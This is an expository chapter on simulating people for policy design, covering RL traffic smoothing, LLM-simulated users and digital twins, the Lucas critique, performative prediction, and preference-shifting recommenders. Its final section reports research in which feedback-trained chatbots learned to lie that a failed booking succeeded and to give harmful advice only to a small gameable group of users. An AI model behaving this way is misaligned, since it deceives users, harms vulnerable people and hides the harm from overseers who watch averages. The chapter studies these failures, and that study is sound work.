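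Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to drive in this way. They recorded journeys on Interstate 24 in Tennessee and replayed them in a single-lane simulation, rather than building and tuning a detailed model of a whole motorway. The program received the speed and distance of the car ahead and some information about traffic further on. When it controlled 4% of the cars, simulated fuel use fell by more than 15% on journeys with many stop-and-go waves. The benefit persisted when the researchers added lane changes, which the basic simulation left out.

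The road test took place from 14 to 18 November 2022 with 100 Nissan Rogues, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). The project had several programs for planning speeds and several for controlling the cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) reports that engineers tried most of the combinations between the simulations and the main test.

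BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), which summarises an account by the Berkeley researchers, reports an energy saving of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. The simulated figure is close to this but not directly comparable, because it covers journeys chosen for their many waves. The range is also not a margin of error. Traffic changes from day to day with the weather, accidents and the number of travellers, and nobody could observe the same five days without the controlled cars. Thousands of passing vehicles therefore provide only a few independent comparisons, as in a switchback experiment.

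Even so, this is better evidence than that from the AI Economist or the epidemic simulator, because the learned policy ran among ordinary drivers on the road it was meant for. The designers also had an easier problem, because drivers respond to the car in front within seconds, they have few options, and the recordings came from the same motorway. But a week was too short to find out whether other drivers would learn to cut into the gaps the controlled cars left.

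## Language models as simulated people

Cloned shoppers and simulated workers choose from a short list of actions, but real people also misread messages, argue with customer-service programs and change their minds halfway through a request. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can imitate this behavior because it learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Like an agent with written rules, it can respond to a policy that no service has tried. Designers use language models both as *simulated users*, who talk to a service or take part in a platform, and as *simulated populations*, whose answers replace those of real people in a survey or an experiment.

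### Giving the model a person to play

The cheapest way to simulate a person is with a demographic prompt. The designer writes something like "You are a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who usually votes Republican", adds a question and records the answer. The model relies on what its training text contained about such people, so it gives much the same answer for any two nurses who fit the profile, even if they have little else in common.

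A longer prompt can describe one real individual. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for around two hours each. The researchers then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Other researchers use answers to a long questionnaire instead. Researchers call a language model prompted this way a *digital twin* of the person.

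The third method changes the model itself. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, on the users' half of real conversations with chatbots. This is behavioural cloning in which the actions are sentences. It takes a lot of data, but it corrects a basic problem with using ordinary chatbots to simulate people. Developers train those chatbots to be helpful, patient and clear, and many users are none of these.

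### Four standards of success

A simulator can match individuals, averages, the effects of an intervention, or the ranking of policies, and it can match one of these without matching another. Suppose the reminder service tries two new messages on real users and in three simulators. The table shows how many users practise.

| | No reminder | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 10% | 12% | 11% |
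| Overkeen simulator | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| Oversensitive simulator | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Close simulator | 10% | 11% | 12% |

The overkeen simulator gets every average wrong by 20 points but both effects exactly right. The oversensitive simulator exaggerates both effects fivefold but still ranks the messages correctly. The close simulator gets every average within one point, but it is the only one that would lead the service to choose the wrong message. The table doesn't show whether any of the simulators matches individuals. If 12 of 100 real users practise after message A, a simulator could correctly predict that number but be wrong about which users practise.

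The service needs only the right ranking to choose one message for everybody. A policy that picks a different message for each user also depends on which users respond to which messages. The size of an effect matters when an action has harmful side effects. If the irritation from each reminder later reduces the number of lessons by 0.03, message A does more harm than good to real users, because it adds only 0.02. In the oversensitive simulator, it would still have a net gain of 0.07.

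### Simulated customers

τ-bench is a popular test of customer-service programs. A language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and the program handles the request using a database and a set of company rules. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's place. They worked through the same 165 tasks with the same program, based on GPT-5.2, and the researchers compared them with 31 simulators.

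The comparison covered how customers write, how much information they give at once, how they deal with uncertainty, how they react when things go wrong, how often the program succeeds with them, and how they rate it afterwards. Each part has a score out of 100, and the overall score is the average. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5 scored 72.4 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini 72.1, so greater general ability did little to make the simulated customers more realistic.

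The simulated customers were too easy to serve. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. A person might ask for help with a return and wait for questions, while a simulator often supplied the name, email address and order number at once. The program succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulators. A program trained on such customers would get little practice with vague or impatient ones.

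The ratings were also unreliable. GPT-5.1 rated the program's human-likeness higher than people did, by more than half the scale. τ-bench's automatic score checks whether the database ends up in the right state, but people judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. A designer who used either measure as a reward would train the program towards something customers don't want.

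When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like a person on 50 tasks, some features of its messages became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The gap between simulated and real users may be even larger in practice, because the 451 people were also acting. Someone whose own flight has been cancelled would probably be less patient than a volunteer with a script.

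### Unequal accuracy across groups

An average over all customers can hide large differences between them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as both the program and the simulated customer. It used 18 tasks, chosen so that the program's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With real people, the program succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people.

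A company that relied on the simulation would therefore have been almost exactly right about one group and 11 points too optimistic about the other. Even the accurate average was partly due to errors cancelling out. Across difficulty levels, the simulated success rate was off by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of this error comes from the design, because the researchers simulated each task only five times and a task can fail all five times by chance. But both groups did the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

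The result also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same program succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies that tested equally good programs with different simulators could easily conclude that one program was better. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with prompts than Zhou and colleagues did. By telling the simulated customers to be less polite, they reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst.

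### Training with simulated users

Simulated users can be useful for training assistants even when they are unrealistic. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to train assistants to ask users what they want instead of guessing. The method simulates how the conversation might continue after each reply, and rewards replies that lead to a good result later. In a test with 201 people, it increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

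Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulator matters by training copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, differing only in the simulated user. They then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing chatbot to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the one trained with the clone of real users 58.1% of the time.

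The training scores did not reveal this. Training with the role-playing chatbot as the user had raised the assistant's score with that chatbot from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the same assistant scored only 72.9 when the clone played the user. The assistant trained with the clone scored 82.5 with the clone and 88.7 with the role-playing chatbot, which was not used in its training. A designer can therefore check a policy with little effort before trying it on people, by running it in a simulator that was not used to train it.

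A larger model made the clone more useful but did not significantly help the role-playing users. On a test built from recorded requests, the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter clone beat the untrained assistant in 75% of comparisons, up from 68% with the 14-billion-parameter clone. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger clone learns more from the same records, while a stronger chatbot writes more fluently but no more like a typical user.

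CollabLLM also used role-playing users, so its success is hard to reconcile with the 50.6%. The two projects used different rewards, and looking ahead in the conversation may help even when the simulated user is unrealistic. Cloning also has limits. UserLM-8B, an earlier clone trained on the same kind of chatbot conversations, scored only 62.0 in the τ-bench comparison and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty following complex instructions. A clone that is good at asking for help with a blog post may be no use for playing a customer who has to return a specific item on specific terms.

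### PolicySim and platform rules

A simulator of a social platform needs simulated users who respond to one another as well as to the service. In *PolicySim*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one to test rules about which posts people see. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on records from X and Weibo, first to imitate each user's actions and then to prefer the recorded action to alternatives the model had generated. On the X data, this raised the share of actions the model predicted correctly from 61% to 66%. The simulated users remember posts, follow and unfollow one another, and can take several actions in a round.

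A learning program then chooses which posts to show to whom. It estimates the reward from each pairing of a user and a post, and adds a bonus for pairings it knows little about. In one test, the aim was to bring people with opposing views on anti-abortion legislation into contact without abuse. The reward was

(difference in stance / 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

Stances run from −1 to 1, and a reply between people at opposite extremes gets the largest reward. A reply with a toxicity of 0.25 or more gets none. The learned policy raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In another test, the policy controlled how widely users' posts were shown and cut the spread of a false claim from 40% to 24%.

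Huang and colleagues checked the simulated users against recorded data, but they tested the policies only in simulation. While the policy was encouraging contact between opponents, the simulated users' average stance moved from 0.01 to 0.38, towards support for the legislation, although the policy was not rewarded for this. The shift may only reflect how a small language model responds to political posts. If real users responded in the same way, a platform that used the policy to make arguments more civil would also shift public opinion on abortion.

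### How well twins match individuals

Some of the best results for simulated populations come from Park and colleagues. The current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent language model, to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the real person being simulated.

| Source of the answer | Same as the person's answer |
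|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were almost no more accurate than guessing the most popular answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt's accuracy and people's consistency with their own answers. Much shorter interviews might be enough, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed 80% of each transcript.

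Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4.1 to make twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on 1,784 of those people and their twins. The outcomes included whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For versions given only demographics, it was 0.15. On a measure of how close each simulated answer was to the person's own, the twins scored 0.748 and the demographic versions 0.746.

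The twins' average answer typically differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. The average of a random sample of ten people has a standard error of about 0.32 standard deviations. A large panel of twins therefore estimates the average answer to a new question about as well as a random sample of ten people.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each outcome, and they point out that Park's team had originally calculated correlations across questions for each person. If nearly everyone in a survey approves of libraries and disapproves of littering, a model that gives the same popular answers for every participant will correlate strongly with each of them, even though its answers show nothing about how they differ.

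The questions also differed. Park's interviews contained the answer to about one survey item in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten, whereas an old questionnaire may give little basis for predicting whether somebody would share a new article. Park and colleagues found a similar limit in their own data. When participants played economic games for real money, the twins with full histories predicted their choices no better than the demographic versions or the sample average did. Most policies depend on what people do, so this is a more serious weakness for a designer than an error about attitudes.

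Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found more progress in reproducing 16 well-known results about biased judgement. DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced seven of them and the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, but Gemma-4-31B, another recent model, reproduced only five.

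Language models may reproduce the results of well-known experiments because they have read about them. Peng's digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one. When a designer tests a new policy, there are never earlier results for the models to have read.

The errors are also systematic. Peng's twins gave less varied answers than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and accepted hiring by algorithm more readily. In a scenario about a vaccine, five of the models that Zhang and Ma tested refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, compared with roughly 45% of people. A health service that tested a vaccination campaign on those models would have few simulated refusers to try to persuade.

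In the 19 studies, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer information seems to reduce such differences. In Park's study, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency varied by 3.5 points between those groups. The difference in accuracy by religious attendance, however, grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

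A designer who only needs to know how groups differ may not need twins. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that uses no interviews and runs on a laptop. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a conventional statistical model.

Companies are already building simulated people, although these questions remain unsettled. Investors value Simile at $2 billion and its rival Aaru at nearly $1 billion, according to *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Park and two of his co-authors are among the founders of Simile, which has built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to help get patients to take their medicines as prescribed. The article also says that Aaru's forecast of the 2024 US election was wrong and that the industry has no common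 standard for checking accuracy.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Language models are often better at predicting the effect of a change than at predicting individuals. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in survey experiments that other researchers had run on representative samples of Americans. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about, and GPT-4 predicted the effects at least as accurately as human forecasters did.

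The results were much weaker for field experiments, which measure behaviour in ordinary life, and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women. A personalised policy depends on those differences. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites more encouraging work on economic field experiments, but that work also found blind spots concerning gender, ethnicity and social norms.

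A high correlation means that the model's results can be used to distinguish stronger interventions from weaker ones, even if the estimated sizes are badly wrong. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues found that the effects among the twins with full histories had a correlation of 0.92 with the effects among people, but were typically 4.9 times too large. With demographic prompts, they were 8.2 times too large. By the usual sample-size rule, a designer who planned a trial from an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about 1/24 of the people needed. The test of morning against evening reminders would have about 160 users in each group instead of 3,900.

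The exaggeration varies, so dividing every prediction by five would not reliably correct it. In one of the five experiments, people showed no clear effect, but the demographic simulation showed a statistically significant one.

In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati at Stanford tested a network of simulated people against a real experiment. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook showed millions of users a reminder to vote, with or without the faces of friends who had already voted. Shirani and Bayati repeated this with 20,000 language-model agents, using profiles from US census data and a network copied from Twitter. For 30 simulated days, the agents read posts, wrote their own and decided whether to vote.

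In the simulation, the message with friends' faces worked better than the plain one, as it had in reality. But Kwok (2025) reports in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* that it raised turnout by 3.9%, compared with about 0.4% in the real experiment. One reason is that the agents saw election messages for a month, while Facebook's users saw theirs on one day. Shirani also suggests that agents give their full attention to every message, while real users soon scroll on to other posts.

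By contrast, influence between friends was much weaker in the simulation than in the real experiment. The agents knew one another only through the network, and had no spouses or colleagues to go to the polling station with. A campaign could have used the simulation to choose the better message, but would have gotten badly wrong estimates of how many votes the message would bring in and how many of them would come through friends.

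### Combining twins with real people

Twins can be useful even when their answers are biased, provided that the designer also asks some real people. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for combining the two. Some people answer the question, and twins predict the answers both of those people and of a larger group whom nobody asks. The estimate is

average real answer + λ × (average prediction for the people not asked − average prediction for the people asked)

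where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the twins get.

Suppose the reminder service asks 500 users whether they would accept daily reminders, and 55% say yes. Their twins' predictions average 70%, while those for 10,000 other users average 72%. The twins overstate acceptance, but if they do so equally in both groups, subtracting 70 from 72 cancels the error. The two-point difference then suggests that the 500 users happened to be slightly less keen than the rest. With λ = 1, the service adds the full two points to 55%, giving an estimate of 57%. If the correlation between users' answers and their twins' predictions is only 0.2, and both vary by similar amounts, the best λ is about 0.19 and the estimate is 55.4%.

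The saving depends on that correlation, written ρ. With n people asked and N not asked, the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

At a correlation of 0.2, ρ² is 0.04, so a survey that needed 1,000 people would still need 960 even with an unlimited number of twins. With only as many extra twins as real respondents, it would need 980. Halving the number of people would take a correlation of about 0.71, even with unlimited twins. Each twin also requires a real person to answer many questions first, and the questionnaire behind Peng's twins took people nearly two and a half hours.

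*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether twins reach the required correlation in practice. It uses 12 experiments on biased judgement and twins that other researchers had made with GPT-4.1-mini from the same questionnaire. When the goal is to measure an effect, the twins have to predict who will respond more or less strongly than others who saw the same version of the question, and reproducing the average difference between the versions doesn't help.

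One experiment tested framing, or whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, which is a successful replication by most standards. But within each version, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so a twin could not stand in for an individual participant. Another experiment tested whether people respond to proportions rather than absolute numbers. It had the highest correlation of the 12 experiments, at 0.26, but the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

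The median correlation was 0.03. Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it planned to. This requires ρ² above 0.1, or a correlation of about 0.32. At the studies' actual sizes, the method failed in all 500 attempts for each of the 12 experiments.

The researchers also tested newer models on an easier question, how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. A twin given a person's party already has highly relevant information for this question. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.22. The largest possible saving with any of them was 6.9%, and when the researchers estimated λ from a small real sample, using the twins often made the result less precise than ignoring them. The average error in the size of the overestimates fell from 44.8 points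 with GPT-4.1-mini to 23.3 with GPT-5.4, but the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, the averages also improved, but the correlation fell slightly.

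## When people change in response to the policy

Designers fit a simulator to people who have not yet experienced the new policy. Even a simulator that copies those people perfectly can be wrong after the launch, because they learn what the policy rewards or because the policy changes what they want. The policy itself causes these changes, whereas drift from outside causes, such as a recession or a rival app, would have happened under any policy.

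### The Lucas critique

Suppose the language app charges $10 a month for a subscription. Each month, 10,000 regular users pay. Another 1,000 stop practising for a week, and only 10% of them renew. The company sends a surprise half-price offer to a random half of the lapsed users, and 30% of that half renew. A simulator fitted to these results predicts that offering the discount to all 1,000 would raise their total payments from $1,000 to $1,500 a month.

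The trial was sound, and its prediction holds as long as users don't expect the offer. Once they learn that a week off earns a discount, some regular users will skip a week to get it. If 500 of them do, the company loses $2,500, five times what it gained. It starts to lose money overall at 100 users. More records of the same kind would not have helped, because nobody in them had a reason to lapse on purpose.

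People decide what to do partly according to the rules they face, so a model fitted under one set of rules can fail under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and it became known as the Lucas critique. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains it with American football. A team on its fourth and last attempt to advance the ball, deep in its own end of the field, almost always kicks the ball away. A model fitted to a season of games would predict this correctly against any opponent. If the league then allowed six attempts, the team would stop kicking on the fourth.

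Lucas was mainly concerned with inflation. In British records going back to 1861, unemployment tended to be low when wages rose quickly, and many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas thought the pattern arose because firms produce more when they mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for each percentage point of inflation that firms did not expect. If they expect 2% and get 4%, output is 1% above normal. If the government then aims for 4% every year, it gets the extra output only until firms expect 4%. After that, output returns to normal but inflation stays higher.

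The critique shows that a fitted rule can fail, but not how quickly or how badly. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy sharply to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that this directly altered the relation between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982. He did find substantial evidence that it altered the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. This may be because bond traders watch the central bank closely, while most firms and workers do not.

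Economists usually respond by modelling what people want and what they can do, then calculating how they would behave under each policy. The AI Economist's learning agents work this way. The approach Sargent describes also assumes people understand the rules they face. In the subscription example, it would predict that users exploit the discount from the first day, while a simulator that copies the records would predict that they never do. Real users would probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how easy the rule is to notice and how much they can save.

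### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have formalized this problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a record z, the *performative risk* is

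PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it produces itself:

average of ℓ(z; θ_S) over D(θ_S) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_S), for every θ

A company that retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back, so retraining gives it no reason to change anything. But retraining compares models only on how people behave under the current one, and another model might do better once people had responded to it.

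Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ, and people respond so that the average outcome is a + bθ. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome, so each round of retraining replaces θ with a + bθ.

For the bank, suppose the default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. The other case is a navigation app that predicts delays. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) notes that drivers avoid roads where they expect congestion, which makes the prediction less accurate. Suppose the delay on one road is 30 minutes minus 1.5 times the predicted delay, with a minimum of zero.

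| Round | Predicted default rate | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 8.4% | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 9.4% | 7.5 minutes |
| 4 | 9.7% | 18.8 minutes |
| 5 | 9.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| 6 | 10.0% | 27.2 minutes |

The bank's prediction settles at 10%, which is stable because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The app also has a stable prediction, 12 minutes, but retraining moves its predictions away from it. After the sixth round, the app alternates forever between predicting no delay and predicting 30 minutes. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by b, so retraining converges only if b is between −1 and 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves a similar rule for models that make many predictions at once.

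Perdomo and colleagues' general condition for convergence is

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast the function's slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. ε is 0.4 for the bank and 1.5 for the app.

### Stable models that are not the best

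Another example from Perdomo and colleagues distinguishes stability from optimality. Suppose a model predicts that 50% + θ of one group will repay a loan and 50% − θ of another. The true rates are 50% plus or minus (20 points + 0.2θ), because the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The stable θ is 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25 points. At that value, the model predicts that 75% of the first group will repay, and 75% do.

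The optimal θ is 20 / (1 − 0.4), or about 33 points. This model predicts that 83% of the better group will repay, and only 77% do, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. Its exaggerated predictions push both groups towards more extreme behaviour, which is easier to predict. A model that is optimal in this sense can therefore gain accuracy by making people more predictable.

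If people respond only weakly, the stable and optimal models are close together. When the response is stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges to a model with the highest possible performative risk.

Many real responses are abrupt. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite research on Wisconsin schools that found a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff. A jump like this can leave a model with no stable prediction. Suppose one type of student graduates 80% of the time with help and 40% without, and the school helps them if the prediction is 50% or less. If the model predicts 40%, the school helps and 80% graduate. The retrained model then predicts 80%, so the school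 stops helping and 40% graduate.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the model vary. If the school retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest ones, its prediction settles near 50%, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. About a quarter of these students get help and 50% graduate overall, so no fixed prediction would have been more accurate on the same records. Farina and Perdomo prove that, however people respond, a learning program reaches a stable mixture of models like this whenever its average regret, measured against the best single model in hindsight, falls to zero.

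The theorem is remarkably general, but its guarantee covers only the accuracy of the predictions, and a school presumably cares more about whether its students graduate. In the example, three-quarters of the students don't get help that would double their chance of graduating.

Mixtures also avoid a computational problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the response is even slightly too strong for retraining to converge, finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast method is known. The road example takes one line of algebra to solve, but the difficulty appears when many predictions affect one another.

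Another drawback is the number of models that a company must try on its whole population. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their new method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) launches, where d is the number of settings in the model and ε is now the permitted error. With 10 settings and an error of 0.001, this is about 70 launches, ignoring constants and smaller factors, which would take perhaps two years. In the worst case, no method can reach high accuracy with far fewer launches. People may also take a long time to react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a bank sees the effect of a new lending rule only when applicants apply again.

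### Policies that act repeatedly

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to policies that take many actions, where the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states both depend on the policy in use. Its simplest example can be retold with two kinds of reminder, requests and praise. If a share θ of the reminders is praise, the chance of a lesson is 0.5 + 0.2θ after a request and 0.5 − 0.2θ after praise.

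If an app sends only requests, the user does a lesson half the time. If a quarter of its messages are praise instead, the user does a lesson after 55% of the requests and 45% of the praise, or 52.5% of messages overall. But a program retrained on those records drops the praise, because requests have the higher rate, and the overall rate returns to 50%. The requests-only policy is stable, because when the app sends no praise, the two messages look equally good.

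Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the designer adds a large enough penalty on concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty's weight must exceed

12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is again the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, the weight is about 2 million, while the discounted reward can't exceed 10. A program with such a penalty would mostly spread its choices evenly and ignore the reward. Smaller penalties may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

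Randomising helps less here than it does with predictions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a mixture of policies can always reach *local* stability, meaning that no change of action looks worthwhile in the situations the policies already produce. A very different policy might still do better by leading people into situations the current policies rarely reach. Ruling this out requires a limit on how much the policy can alter the transitions between situations, and even then some gap in performance may remain however long the program trains.

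Most of this research has aimed at stable policies, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises as suboptimal. Newer algorithms can reach the optimal policy under further conditions. But an optimal policy raises a different problem for designers, because all reward counts equally in the definition, including reward that the policy gets by changing people into better customers.

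### Recommenders that shift preferences

A recommender that maximises long-term engagement has a reason to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers estimate such changes before they launch a new policy. The method works as follows:

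1. Collect histories of what the service showed each user and what the user chose.
2. Train a model to estimate the user's current preferences from the history, by requiring those preferences to explain the next choice.
3. Let the new policy choose what to show, have the model predict the choice, and add both to the history.
4. Repeat, and record how the estimated preferences move.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The designer also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two standards. They evaluate the chosen items by the user's initial preferences, and also by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes under that random recommender natural preference shifts.

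The researchers tested the idea only on simulated users, so that they could compare the estimates with the true preferences. Each user's taste was a point on a circle. All users started near the same point, and their choices became more predictable near certain other points, which gave a recommender an incentive to move them there. The table shows the average total score for each recommender when they trained it directly on these users. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.

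| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users towards one region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalised recommender's high sum is expected, since it was trained to maximise that sum. The more useful result is that it lost 30% of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might not.

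A real service would have to train against the learned model of its users. When the researchers did this, the penalised policy scored 15.52 with the "true" users and the unpenalised one 3.36. Under the learned model, the penalised policy still scored higher, but the unpenalised one scored 7.17, more than twice its true score. This inflated score looks like model exploitation, and it made a manipulative policy seem less harmful than it was.

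### Learning to manipulate a few users

The recommender in Carroll's experiment could change people only through the items it showed, but a chatbot can also flatter, encourage or lie to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

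In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use, and some rated it highly when it encouraged these habits. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

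The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful advice. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice, while behaving properly with nearly everybody else.

An example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose harmful advice raises the average rating from 0.3 to 0.9 among gameable users but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 among the others. Giving it to everybody would cut the overall average by about 0.67, while giving it only to the gameable 2% would raise the average by 0.012. That gain is small, but no part of the reward offsets it, so a program that can tell the users apart will keep shifting toward giving harmful advice only to the gameable ones. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would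 see a slight improvement.

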